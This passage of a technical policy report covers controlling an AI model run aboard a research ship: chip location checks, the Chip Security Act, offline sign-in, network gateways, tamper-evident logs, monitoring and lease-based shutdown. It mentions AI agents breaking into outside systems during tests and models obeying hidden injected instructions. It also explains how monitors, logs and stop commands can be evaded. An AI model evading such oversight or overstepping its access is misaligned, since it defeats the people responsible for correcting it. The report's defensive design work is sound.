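Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips but does not give its accuracy. The vessel's H200s are the same generation as the H100, so they can probably answer such challenges too. Before relying on this, the institute should ask Nvidia how much the signing time varies, since a 5 ms variation corresponds to 750 km.

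### Why the check says little about a ship

The check is suited to detecting the most common kind of smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, where they import chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China. If the chips are supposed to be in a wired data centre in Kuala Lumpur, a landmark server in the same city can confirm that they are within 300 km, which rules out China.

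For a ship using a satellite link, the circle has a radius of 6,000 km and covers about a fifth of the Earth's surface. If the landmark server is in Southampton, the circle excludes Beijing but includes Moscow and Tehran, the capitals of two countries under US arms embargoes. A circle around a server in Singapore includes Beijing, so a passing result would do very little to reassure a developer or an export officer in either case.

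Most of the 40 ms comes from waiting for a transmission slot, queueing and crossing the ground network, not from the ship's distance. If the satellite is 550 km directly overhead and the ground station is nearby, the signal needs only about 7 ms to travel from the ground station to the ship and back. More landmark servers don't help much because every challenge still uses the same satellite link. The check is useless with a geostationary satellite, which is almost 36,000 km up. The round trip takes at least 480 ms, which gives a distance limit of about 72,000 km, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

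The operator can learn more from the check if shore staff time replies from the ship's router and the chips at the same moment and compare the delays. Bad weather would slow both. If a thief had moved the chips elsewhere and was relaying the challenges over a second satellite link, the chips' replies would take roughly 40 ms longer while the router's stayed the same. This could expose an ordinary thief, but not a dishonest site holder, who can also slow down the router.

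The check is much stronger in port, where the ship can connect to a wired network with a landmark server nearby. The check doesn't need the model's weights, so the crew can run it while the sealed model is shut down.

### Other ways to find the ship

Satellite navigation is far more precise, locating a receiver to within a few metres. The receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. These signals are extremely weak when they arrive, so a small transmitter can drown them out. This is called *jamming*. In *spoofing*, somebody transmits imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. In June 2017, crews of ships in the Black Sea reported that their receivers had placed them at an airport.

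Those crews were probably spoofed by someone else. A dishonest site holder has an easier job, because it can unplug the antenna and connect a signal simulator to the cable. It could also use software to change the position after the receiver calculates it. The receiver should therefore sign each position inside a sealed box, although this doesn't protect the antenna cable.

Galileo, the European navigation system, has offered free authentication since July 2025. It adds codes to its navigation data so that a receiver can check that the data came from Galileo. A spoofer can no longer invent the data, but can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a slight delay. Authentication doesn't prevent jamming either.

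An inertial unit uses motion sensors to track how far the ship has moved from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but its errors grow with time. A good unit might drift by about one nautical mile an hour. That is almost 4 km over the ship's average outage of two hours, and around 310 km over a week.

The satellite operator's record of the terminal's position is useful because it doesn't come through the ship's software. A port inspector can find the actual chips and compare their serial numbers with the list made in Southampton.

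| Method | What it locates | Precision on the vessel | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay check by satellite | Chips | About 6,000 km | Extract a chip's signing key |
| Delay check by cable in port | Chips | A few hundred kilometres | Extract a chip's signing key |
| Ordinary satellite navigation | Receiver's antenna | A few metres | Jam or imitate the signals |
| Authenticated Galileo signals | Receiver's antenna | A few metres | Jam or rebroadcast the signals |
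| Inertial record | Sensor unit | About 4 km after two hours, 310 km after a week | Tamper with the unit or separate it from the chips |
| Terminal's position | Terminal | Depends on what the operator will share | Separate the terminal from the chips |
| Port inspection | Chips | Exact, on that day | Remove chips after the inspection |

Other sites need a different mix of checks. A container at a fixed base with a fibre connection can use the delay check much as a data centre does. A satellite follows a predictable orbit that governments and companies track from the ground, so its location is rarely in doubt. A floating platform with no crew may go for months without an inspection, so its owner has to rely on navigation signals and the satellite terminal.

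### Telling theft from bad weather

The most common failure is a loss of contact, which a thief would also cause by switching everything off. The length of the outage helps to tell the two apart. If the ship's outages average two hours and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the chance that one lasts more than 12 hours is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. With 50 outages a year, the ship would have one that long about every eight years. Long outages are probably more common than this in practice, because a storm can break the antenna. Still, 12 hours without contact is unusual enough to justify a phone call.

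Bad weather tends to slow or stop everything that uses the link at once, including the crew's email and replies from the router and the GPUs. If several GPUs stop responding while the crew's email works normally, that looks much more like theft. A single unresponsive GPU is more likely to be broken than stolen.

The clearest sign of theft is a registered chip responding through someone else's internet connection. A careful thief would prevent that, and would wait for a storm before touching the rack so that the lost connection looked like a weather outage.

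Navigation failures are easy to misread. If the ship's reported position disappears or jumps 500 km in an hour while the terminal's position barely changes, somebody is probably jamming or spoofing navigation signals in the area, and other ships nearby may be reporting the same problem. A false position that moves slowly is more worrying, because a dishonest site holder could generate a believable track along the approved route. The track therefore needs to be checked against at least one source that the site holder doesn't control.

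### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is close to making checks of this kind a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House in May 2025. The text his office published would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The version he proposed adding to the House defence bill in June 2026 is slower and more flexible.

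*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered product exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds.

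A mechanism doesn't have to track the chip electronically. Under the text, periodic on-site audits or inventories also qualify, as do periodic statements from a reliable organisation that it can account for all its chips. A delay-based check through a landmark server is another option. Commerce can vary the requirements by region and company.

The text covers chips designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it would cover the H200s even though the vessel isn't a data centre. Chips that stay in the United States are exempt. The text doesn't clearly impose duties on chips exported before the rules take effect, but a later reexport could make them subject to the rules. The institute might therefore face the same uncertainty about port calls as it does under existing export law.

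Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and could require suppliers to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The text requires Commerce to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due. This matters for ships because a supplier that had to report every missed check would send about 50 false alarms a year for this vessel alone.

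The text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely, and a geofence would stop it from working outside an approved area. Nor does the text direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or any mechanism that would meaningfully undermine cybersecurity.

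CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, calls this an explicit prohibition on kill switches. The wording seems narrower. It prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require kill switches, but leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. The Act wouldn't stop a developer and a site holder from agreeing that the key service will release a model's key only in certain places. That would geofence the model, while the chips would still work anywhere.

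### The argument over tracking chips

Supporters argue that the US has rules about where chips may go but no good way to check whether buyers follow them. Transformer describes BIS as extremely short of resources and cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says exporters need confidence that the chips don't end up with the Chinese military.

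The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes the bill as a low-cost addition to existing enforcement and says it does not involve GPS tracking. GeoComply's paper of the same name (2026) says exporters should verify rather than trust, but GeoComply sells location verification and would probably gain customers from the law.

Nvidia's slogan against such measures was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also said there was no evidence of any chip diversion, which was hard to reconcile with the reporting even then. A delay check needs only a signature and a time, and it doesn't give the landmark server control over the chip. But software that answers challenges from outside can have bugs, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned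 about this risk in an earlier version of the bill. That version would also have required the government to study kill switches and ways to verify what a chip was computing. The June 2026 text mentions kill switches only to limit them.

Hoefer raised the related problem that a tracking system could expose sensitive locations, which matters more at remote sites. If a foreign navy puts covered chips in a container on a warship, a record of the chips' location also reveals the ship's. An enemy that broke into the record could use it to target the ship. The navy would much rather have an inspector count its chips in port, and the June text could allow that.

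The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, quotes this warning and compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he expects chip buyers will likewise turn to suppliers such as Huawei. The comparison has some force, since customers dislike being tracked by a foreign government. However, an annual inventory is a fairly small burden, whereas the 1998 law made the whole sale harder. The June text also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and its other waiver conditions are met.

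Nvidia has since made the claim of infeasibility harder to defend. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require customers outside the US that are neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track where processors are for US government audits. A large wired data centre is much easier to track than a ship, though, and a research institute isn't a neocloud, so the announcement doesn't show what the institute would have to install.

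### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, but accounts of the vote differ. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which leaves no record of individual votes. *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, gave the result as 42–0. The official Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026) confirms that the committee sent the bill forward with amendments but gives no count.

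FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025), also lists a recorded vote of 42–0. This is probably correct, because the entry uses the formal wording for a recorded vote and the count matches the sponsor's figure. The committee may have held a voice vote first and a recorded vote later the same day. Either way, nobody has reported any opposition in the committee.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version already included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips. Kasanmascheff (2026), however, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, described the Senate language as a proposed amendment and said the House-passed version had nothing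 comparable. If that is right about the House version, Huizenga's June amendment didn't make it in.

Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three bills in the final package, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. As of 4 December, Congress had not released or passed the package. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. People familiar with the talks said the bills had changed very little, so the June text is a good guide, but the institute should check the final wording.

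If the president signs the package in late December and the deadlines stay the same, Commerce will have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by about July 2027, propose rules by September and finish them by December. A ship that the institute fits out in spring 2027 will sail before anyone knows exactly what the rules require.

### A location rule for the vessel

If the ship carries only the open model, the institute just needs to log the ship's position daily and check the chips' serial numbers in Southampton before and after each voyage.

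For a sealed copy, the key service should also check that the ship's signed position is inside the agreed area and that the satellite operator places the terminal within 50 km of that position before it releases a key. All 16 registered GPUs should answer through that terminal. After subtracting the signing time, their replies should be no more than 20 ms slower than the router's. A tolerance of 50 km is fine in the open ocean but far too large in the Singapore Strait, where it would include other countries' waters. This is another reason to shut down the sealed model before the ship gets there.

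While the link is up, the shore should repeat these checks every hour. If the ship's top speed is 15 knots, it can cover at most 28 km between two checks, so a larger jump means that at least one position is wrong. The operator and the developer should agree on the responses before the ship sails:

| What the shore sees | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Everything silent for less than 12 hours | Bad weather or an ordinary fault | Wait |
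| Everything silent for 12 hours or more | Unclear | Call the captain on a separate radio or satellite phone; repeat all checks before the next key |
| Navigation position lost or jumping, terminal's position steady | Jamming or spoofing | Use the terminal and inertial positions for up to 24 hours, then withhold new keys until the receiver recovers |
| Link normal, one GPU silent | Broken GPU | Ask the captain for photographs of the rack and its seals the same day |
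| Link normal, several GPUs silent or all replies about 40 ms slow | Possible theft | Withhold the next key until the captain has inspected the rack |
| A registered GPU answers through another connection | Theft | Remove the GPU from the approved list and withhold the next key |

The captain should do these inspections, not the technician who looks after the rack. In Southampton, the institute can run the wired delay check on the same day as the serial-number inventory and have an outside auditor sign the results. Commerce may eventually accept that as the periodic audit. The institute should ask before paying for tracking software built for data centres.

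## Controlling who uses the model and recording what it does

Somebody aboard can use the model for work the institute never approved, even when the weights are safe and the chips are in the right place. Organisations usually guard against this with a sign-in service and a log, both of which normally run in a data centre. Dell Technologies' *Architecting the Sovereign Edge* (2026), a white paper from a company that sells computers for remote sites, points out that compliance frameworks tend to assume constant contact with both. The developer of the vessel's hosted model can check users and keep records on its own servers, but the model on board, whether open or sealed, needs its own arrangements for both.

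### Signing in without the shore

An *identity provider* is the service that checks who somebody is and what they may do. If the vessel's identity provider is ashore, every link outage locks the scientists out of the onboard model just when they need it. The usual remedy is to keep a copy of the staff directory on board. Sign-in must also work offline, which a plug-in security key does, unlike a code sent by text message. Okta (2024) describes a product for the US military that holds a local directory of users and roles, supports sign-in methods that resist phishing, and synchronises in both directions when the link returns. Akamai advertises a very similar product. The design is sensible, but both companies' descriptions are sales material and don't report test results.

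Making offline access too strict can backfire. Strata's *Zero Trust in the dark* warns that soldiers who can't sign in may start sharing credentials, and the log then shows the wrong person. Strata sells identity software, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the warning is plausible because people share passwords in ordinary offices too.

A dismissed user can keep access after a manager ashore closes the account. If the link is up, the ship gets the change at the next synchronisation. If the link is down, the account works until contact returns or the stored credential expires, whichever comes first. The vessel's link is down about 1% of the time, so the delay will usually be short. A site that is out of contact for a month needs credentials that expire automatically.

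*Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (2026), a preprint on disconnected military sensors, proposes reducing rights in steps after 24, 48 and 72 hours without contact. The proposal is based on estimates rather than a working system, but the times are easy to adapt. On the vessel, scientists could keep access for 72 hours, while administrators' rights lapse after 12. A 12-hour outage happens about once in eight years, according to the estimate used for the location checks. The captain should hold a sealed emergency credential for such an outage, because somebody may need to repair the server after the administrators' rights have lapsed.

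Expiring credentials need the same protected clock as a local verifier. The preprint recommends a hardware counter that only goes up, and treats any clock reading earlier than the start of the mission as a sign of tampering. A dead clock battery would produce the same reading, so the safe response is to withdraw access until somebody investigates.

A person dismissed at sea stays on the ship until the next port, so the captain needs to be able to close their account on board, without waiting for the shore. Two-way synchronisation could then reopen the account if the shore's copy still lists it as active. The stricter entry should apply until a manager ashore has reviewed it. Creating accounts offline needs similar care. Okta's product can issue temporary credentials to people who have lost their badges, but a friendly administrator could use the same feature to readmit the person the captain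 has just removed.

### Separating users from administrators

The technician who keeps the servers running needs broad rights over the machines, but has no need to read the scientists' requests or delete the record of them. The vessel can divide the work like this:

| Role | Who holds it | What it allows | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Scientists | Send requests and see their own history | Changing files, tools or accounts |
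| Administrator | Technician | Restart services, replace parts, prepare changes | Deleting logs; changing the model or its safeguards alone |
| Approver | Captain, chief scientist and a manager ashore | Accept or reject prepared changes | Making the changes |
| Reviewer | Someone ashore outside the science team | Read logs and alerts | Changing anything on the ship |

Two people should have to approve any change to the weights, the model's standing instructions, its safety classifiers, its tools, the addresses it may contact or the recording system. One person should be enough to make a safeguard stricter. On the vessel, the second approver can normally be ashore, and a change can wait until a two-hour outage ends. At a site without regular contact, the approvers can sign a package of permitted changes before departure. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* suggests signatures from command,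 legal and safety staff, but concedes that nobody can write rules in advance for a new kind of situation.

An approval is only useful if it identifies what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI sends. One email went to a press address after a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. The firm's policy required a separate authorisation server to record an approval naming the recipient and the fingerprint of the attachment. The server held no such approval, so the firm's claim was false for that email. Likewise, the captain's approval should name the fingerprint of the exact file rather than "the March update", and the technician shouldn't run the approval system.

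Zhao also accepts that people who must approve every small action may start approving them without looking, so one approval can cover a batch if it lists every action in the batch.

### Limiting what the model can reach

A model that only returns text affects the world through the people who read it. Many systems also let the model use tools, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. Such a model is called an *agent*, and the software that passes its requests to the tools is called the *harness*. The harness can block requests, so the operator can decide what the model can do.

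For the plankton work, the model only has to read the image folder, write to a results folder and look up the ship's position. It doesn't need to send email, run arbitrary commands or reach the network that steers the ship. If it has read-only access to the original images, a mistake can't destroy a season's data.

Network access should be blocked by default. A *gateway*, a separate machine through which all traffic must pass, can allow connections to a short list of addresses and block the rest. On the vessel, the list might contain only the institute's data server, the log server and, for a sealed copy, the key service. The gateway should also cap how much data can be sent to each address, because a short list isn't sufficient if one of the addresses accepts unlimited uploads.

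These limits can't depend on the model obeying them, because it may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document it reads. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's case, the test environments were misconfigured, and an off-grid site is at least as easy to misconfigure as a laboratory.

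There is some evidence that confinement works when set up properly. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in an environment whose only exit was a logging proxy, a program that forwards traffic and keeps a copy. No outside connection succeeded in any of 84 runs, but the agents had ordinary programming tasks and no particular reason to break out. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* recommends enforcing the limits in a separate hardened component, like the physical interlock on a machine tool. On the vessel, the gateway should therefore have its own computer and password.

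The model should never administer its own satellite link, even though an AI system could probably manage the bandwidth, weather and antenna settings well. A model that controls the link can add to its own list of allowed addresses and delay the logs and alerts that people ashore rely on. It could also accidentally cut off the people who would correct its mistake. Instead, the model can suggest settings for a person or a simple fixed program to apply.

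### What it costs to send the record home

At full speed, a day's text from the vessel's model comes to

1,000 tokens a second × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 345.6 million bytes, or about 346 megabytes (MB).

The 40 Mbit/s uplink carries 5 MB a second, so sending a day's replies takes about 70 seconds. An average two-hour outage leaves a backlog of 29 MB, which clears in six seconds. Even if requests contained ten times as much text as the replies, sending the whole record would take less than 13 minutes a day. Images are too large to send this way, but the log can list each image's fingerprint while the file stays on the ship's drives.

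Some safety researchers would also like to record a model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute while producing each token. These can show things that the text doesn't. Suppose one layer produces 8,192 values per token, at two bytes each:

8,192 × 2 × 1,000 = 16.4 million bytes a second, or about 131 Mbit/s.

Sending the activations from a single layer would take more than three times the uplink's capacity, and a large model has dozens of layers. The ship could send the activations for one token in a hundred, which would need 1.3 Mbit/s. It would usually be better to analyse them on board with a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise a particular pattern in them. Sending one two-byte score per token would need only 16 kbit/s. The ship could also keep the latest two hours of activations, about 118 gigabytes for one layer, and save them permanently if an alarm went off.

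Full text logging becomes difficult only on much slower links. The table uses speeds that *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* and Dell Technologies give for military and emergency links, and assumes that the link carries only the log.

| Link | Speed | Time to send one day's text |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range radio | 9.6 kbit/s | 80 hours |
| Link 16, a military radio network | 115 kbit/s | 6.7 hours |
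| Datalink for a group of drones | 256 kbit/s | 3 hours |
| Satellite link after a disaster | 2 Mbit/s | 23 minutes |
| The research vessel | 40 Mbit/s | 70 seconds |

On the long-range radio, the backlog of unsent logs grows every day. Compressing the text to a quarter of its size would make it fit, but would leave very little room for anything else. The drone link is fast enough while it is open, but it is open for only minutes in each hour. If it is open for six minutes, it averages 25.6 kbit/s, which is less than the model's 32 kbit/s. Sites like these have to choose what to send. If the average reply is 500 tokens and the operator reserves half of the long-range radio's capacity for logs, about 15% of replies can be sent.

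On the vessel, reading the log is a much bigger problem than sending it. At full speed, the model produces roughly 65 million words a day, which would take one person 180 days of nonstop reading at 250 words a minute. The model will be idle for much of a real voyage, but even a tenth of that output is far too much to read, so software has to filter what people look at.

Dividing a log into fields can make it easier to search. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log with separate fields for what the model proposed, which safeguards checked it, who approved it, what ran and what changed. In an artificial incident, a text search for one safeguard decision returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the right entry. The test conditions favoured this design, but the direction of the result is plausible because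 ordinary server logs are hard to search.

### Making changes to the log visible

Until the link returns, the only copy of the log is on a machine that somebody aboard can alter. A *hash chain* makes alterations visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, typically 32 bytes, that changes completely if the data changes at all. The recorder computes a hash for each log entry from the entry's contents and the hash before it:

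hash of entry 500 = H(contents of entry 500, hash of entry 499).

If someone edits entry 300, its hash changes and no longer matches the value built into entry 301. Deleting or swapping entries breaks the chain in the same way. The recorder also signs the entries with a secret key, so nobody without the key can build a replacement chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts, using five methods, to tamper with short logs protected by a secret key. The check detected every attempt, but the attacker never had the key.

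A hash chain is weakest at its end. When Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, the basic chain did not detect edits or deletions of the final entry because nothing came after it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic design, explains the more general problem that cutting off the last thousand entries leaves a valid, shorter chain. An administrator who controls both the log and the checking software can also rewrite the log from any point and recompute all the hashes.

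The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone else. The vessel could send them ashore every minute, which would use less than 100 kilobytes a day. Once the hash for 2:00 p.m. has reached shore, nobody aboard can change the log up to that point without being caught. *Agent Flight Recorder* publishes such summaries on a blockchain, so that organisations that don't trust each other can check them without first agreeing on a third party to trust. The institute and the developer already know each other, so they can each keep a copy instead.

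This protection does not cover new entries during an outage. If the link fails at 2:00 p.m. and returns at 4:00 p.m., an administrator with the signing key can rewrite two hours of entries before any record of them reaches shore. The technician could also cause an outage by unplugging the antenna. While the link is down, the minute-by-minute hashes can go to a second recorder in a locked cabinet to which only the captain has the key. This recorder can be a very simple machine with almost no storage.

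On slow links, it makes sense to sign one summary for a large batch of log entries instead of sending a signature for each entry. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* gives a size of 3,309 bytes for a signature designed to resist quantum computers, which takes almost three seconds to send at 9.6 kbit/s.

### What an intact log can leave out

A hash chain protects a record as it was written, even if the record is false or leaves something out. Dai and colleagues modified a harness so that it omitted the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in 14 others. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

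The problem also occurs without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing from the record for this reason, or a similar one, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. In all sixteen agent frameworks the researchers examined, the only record came from the framework itself.

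Careful readers often miss altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in a copy of each of 115 records, then asked AI models and people to identify the altered copies. The most reliable model flagged 49% of them, along with 5% of the untouched originals. Panels of three people caught 37% of the altered copies. A reviewer in Southampton would probably be no better at spotting changes to the ship's log.

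Keeping a second record with a program outside the harness worked. This program copied all traffic between the harness and the model and noted every program that ran and every file that changed. The researchers then compared the two records in both directions, using rules they had fixed beforehand. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The outside program has to record actions as well as messages. In another test, the researchers made the harness report a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in the log. The copied messages contained the same false result, but the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, revealed the failure in all 11 relevant runs.

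These programming tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so nobody knows how well the method works over months at sea. It should still suit the vessel, because the gateway can keep the second record on its own computer and the two records together would take less than two and a half minutes of uplink a day.

A vessel that runs its model on board does lose the independent copy of requests that a hosted model's provider would keep. Dai and colleagues considered an operator who rewrites the second record too, and found that the provider still held its own copies of all 708 requests they checked, which matched exactly. Because no outside company has a copy when the model is on board, the regular hashes sent ashore should cover the gateway's record as well as the harness's.

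Someone can also avoid both recorders by running a second copy of the open model. The 1 TB model needs eight of the ship's 16 GPUs, which leaves enough for another copy with no recorder attached. In a sealed deployment, the developer can build the recorder into the approved software, and the key service will withhold the key if anyone removes the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest protecting the gateway in a similar way, though the physical attacks on protected processors would weaken that too. For the open model, the best available check is a separate record of how busy each GPU is, sent ashore with the other logs. If it showed eight GPUs busy while no requests were logged, that would suggest someone was running an unrecorded copy.

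Missing records don't prove misconduct either. In Zhao's case, the firm lost an hour of approval records while moving its storage, so the right finding for an email sent in that hour was "undecidable". If a disk fails on the ship, the reviewer should report the lost records as a fault and not guess what they contained.

### Deciding what people look at first

A classifier on board, like those Anthropic added to Fable 5, can block dangerous requests and replies even during an outage. Operators should improve it ashore, where there are more data and more experts. Help Net Security's *Rethinking AI security architectures beyond Earth* describes satellite security simulations that suggest the same division of work. Training on the ground reached the target accuracy about 13 times faster than training shared across the largest group of satellites, but detection on the ground responded more slowly.

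Small error rates produce a lot of work. At full speed and 500 tokens a reply, the vessel's model gives 172,800 replies a day. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, the reviewer gets about 173 false alarms a day, and at five minutes each they take more than 14 hours. The operator could run flagged exchanges through a larger, slower classifier before a person sees them. It also makes sense to rank alerts by what could happen next:

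| What the system detects | What it sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with an unapproved address, a change without two approvals, or two records that disagree | A short alert and the entries around it | At once to the captain and the shore, by satellite phone if the main link is down |
| Likely serious misuse | The whole exchange | At once to the captain; to the shore as soon as the link allows |
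| Possible minor misuse | The whole exchange | In a daily batch |
| Everything else | The ordinary text log | Overnight |

A simple program can detect all the events in the top row with few false alarms, because none of them requires judging what a conversation means. They should therefore get the most urgent channel. The captain needs written instructions for each alert, because an alarm on a ship with no link is useless if the only person who understands it is ashore. The institute can keep the ordinary log for six months, the minimum that EU law sets for high-risk uses.

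### When the site holder can't share content

Some site holders have good reasons to keep all their exchanges with a model private. A navy's questions may reveal where its ships are going, and a mining company's may reveal what it has found. On the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic can't even see the risk scores recorded by Claude's safeguard.

The site holder can still monitor use internally. The developer can supply the classifier and written guidance, and the site holder can appoint reviewers who have the necessary clearance but don't report to the people using the model. The developer might then receive only monthly counts, such as how many requests the classifier blocked in each category and whether anyone changed its settings. Even these counts can reveal sensitive information, since a sudden rise in use may mean that an operation is about to begin. Rounding the figures and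 delaying them by a few weeks reduces this risk.

The weakness of this approach is that the developer has to trust the counts. Hashes can help, because a site holder can share them without revealing the text behind them. An auditor who later gets permission to see some entries can use the hashes to check whether anybody has changed them. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each entry with its own key, so the site holder can reveal a few entries and keep the rest secret. However, it leaves tool names and times readable, and a classified site would need to encrypt those too. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that lets the operator erase encrypted content without breaking the chain of hashes. This helps privacy, but an auditor who arrives after the erasure can confirm only that an entry existed.

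A cleared auditor could also choose entries at random after the site holder has handed over the hashes. If 1% of entries involve misuse, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one entry in 10,000 does, the chance falls to about 3%. Random checks can therefore expose habitual misuse, such as routine surveillance that the contract forbids, but they will probably miss a single serious incident. Catching such an incident depends on the classifier flagging it and the site holder's own reviewers being willing to report it.

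## Stopping the model when the link may be down

A reviewer who finds serious misuse in the vessel's records will want to stop the model quickly. A provider that hosts the model can close the account. But a model on board keeps running through an outage, so the institute and the developer have to decide before the voyage how people ashore can stop it and what it should do when they can't reach it.

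### Stop commands and leases

A *stop command* is a signed message that makes the software on the ship shut the model down. When the link is up, it takes effect within seconds. It should include a serial number, so that nobody can record an old command and reuse it, and the ship should return a signed receipt. If no receipt arrives, people ashore can't tell whether bad weather blocked the command, somebody jammed it or somebody aboard unplugged the antenna.

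A *lease* is permission to run for a limited time, and the model stops unless operators on shore renew the lease. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a "deadman's switch" of this kind for AI chips, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. The same reasoning applies to a ship. If the lease lasts six hours and the hardware protection holds, the operators know the model will stop within six hours of the last renewal, even if they never hear from the ship again.

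Jamming the link blocks stop commands, so a dishonest site holder could use it to keep the model running if the ship relies on commands alone. If the ship relies on a lease, an enemy could switch the model off by jamming the link until the lease expires. It makes sense to use both designs, because the command is faster and the lease still works when the command doesn't get through, but an enemy could still force a stop by jamming. The site holder should therefore work out the consequences of a forced stop before it agrees to a lease.

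### How a lease works

Leases are a standard tool in computer networks. Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021), in *T-Lease*, describe a *granter*, which owns a resource, and a *holder*, which may use it freely for an agreed term without asking again. Here the granter is the developer's key service ashore and the holder is the protected software on the ship. A six-hour lease would work as follows:

1. **Issue.** The ship's software generates a random number and sends it with its attestation report. If the checks pass, the key service sends the key to the weights and a signed licence that names the chip, the random number and the six-hour term. An old licence won't work because it has the wrong number.
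2. **Renewal.** Every hour, the software sends a new random number. The key service repeats its checks, including the hourly location checks, and signs a new six-hour licence. It doesn't need to send the key again.
3. **Expiry.** If no renewal arrives, the software warns the users an hour before the end. When the six hours are up, it refuses new requests and stops the model.
4. **Wiping.** The software erases the key and the readable weights from the memory of the processors and GPUs. Without this step, the model would be idle but still exposed to anyone who could read that memory. The encrypted file stays on the drive.
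5. **Restart.** The ship has to go through the first step again and reload the weights.

The software should count the six hours from when it sent its request, not from when the licence arrived. Otherwise, a site holder could delay the licence by five hours and keep the model running for 11 hours after the request. Trach and colleagues express this as a rule that the granter's record of the lease must always cover the whole period in the holder's record.

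Even a very long lease won't keep the sealed model running through a power failure, because the server loses its key. Petrie's chips would behave the same way, since their allowance resets to zero whenever they lose power.

### A clock that the site holder can't turn back

A lease is useless if the technician can set the server's clock back an hour every hour. Protected processors don't solve this by themselves because, as Trach and colleagues point out, they protect a program's memory but not its sources of time. Somebody who controls the operating system can change the clock's reading, slow it down, or pause the program and resume it later.

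Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own clock. *SvTPM* (2019) explains that this clock exists partly to support permissions that expire. The operating system can't set the clock, but it carries the messages between the TPM and the program. It can hold back a reading until the lease has expired, so the program acts on a time that was correct when the TPM sent it but is now out of date. Reading a signed time also takes 50 to 600 milliseconds.

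T-Lease instead uses the processor's fast but untrusted time counter and checks it for tampering. An attacker has to interrupt the protected program to change the counter, so the program looks for interruptions. It also times a set of instructions whose speed the attacker can't control, which reveals a slowed clock. T-Lease reduced performance by at most 5% in most of the researchers' tests. However, it depends on two Intel features and protects individual SGX programs, so the institute couldn't simply install it on a protected virtual machine that uses 16 GPUs.

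The vessel's clock doesn't need to be very precise. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) requires trusted time to move only forwards and to stay within a fixed margin of error. On a six-hour lease, an error of a minute would hardly matter. Before delivery, the developer should ask the integrator which clock the lease uses and what happens if somebody pauses the virtual machine. A paused program can't wipe its own memory, so it should at least require a new licence when it resumes.

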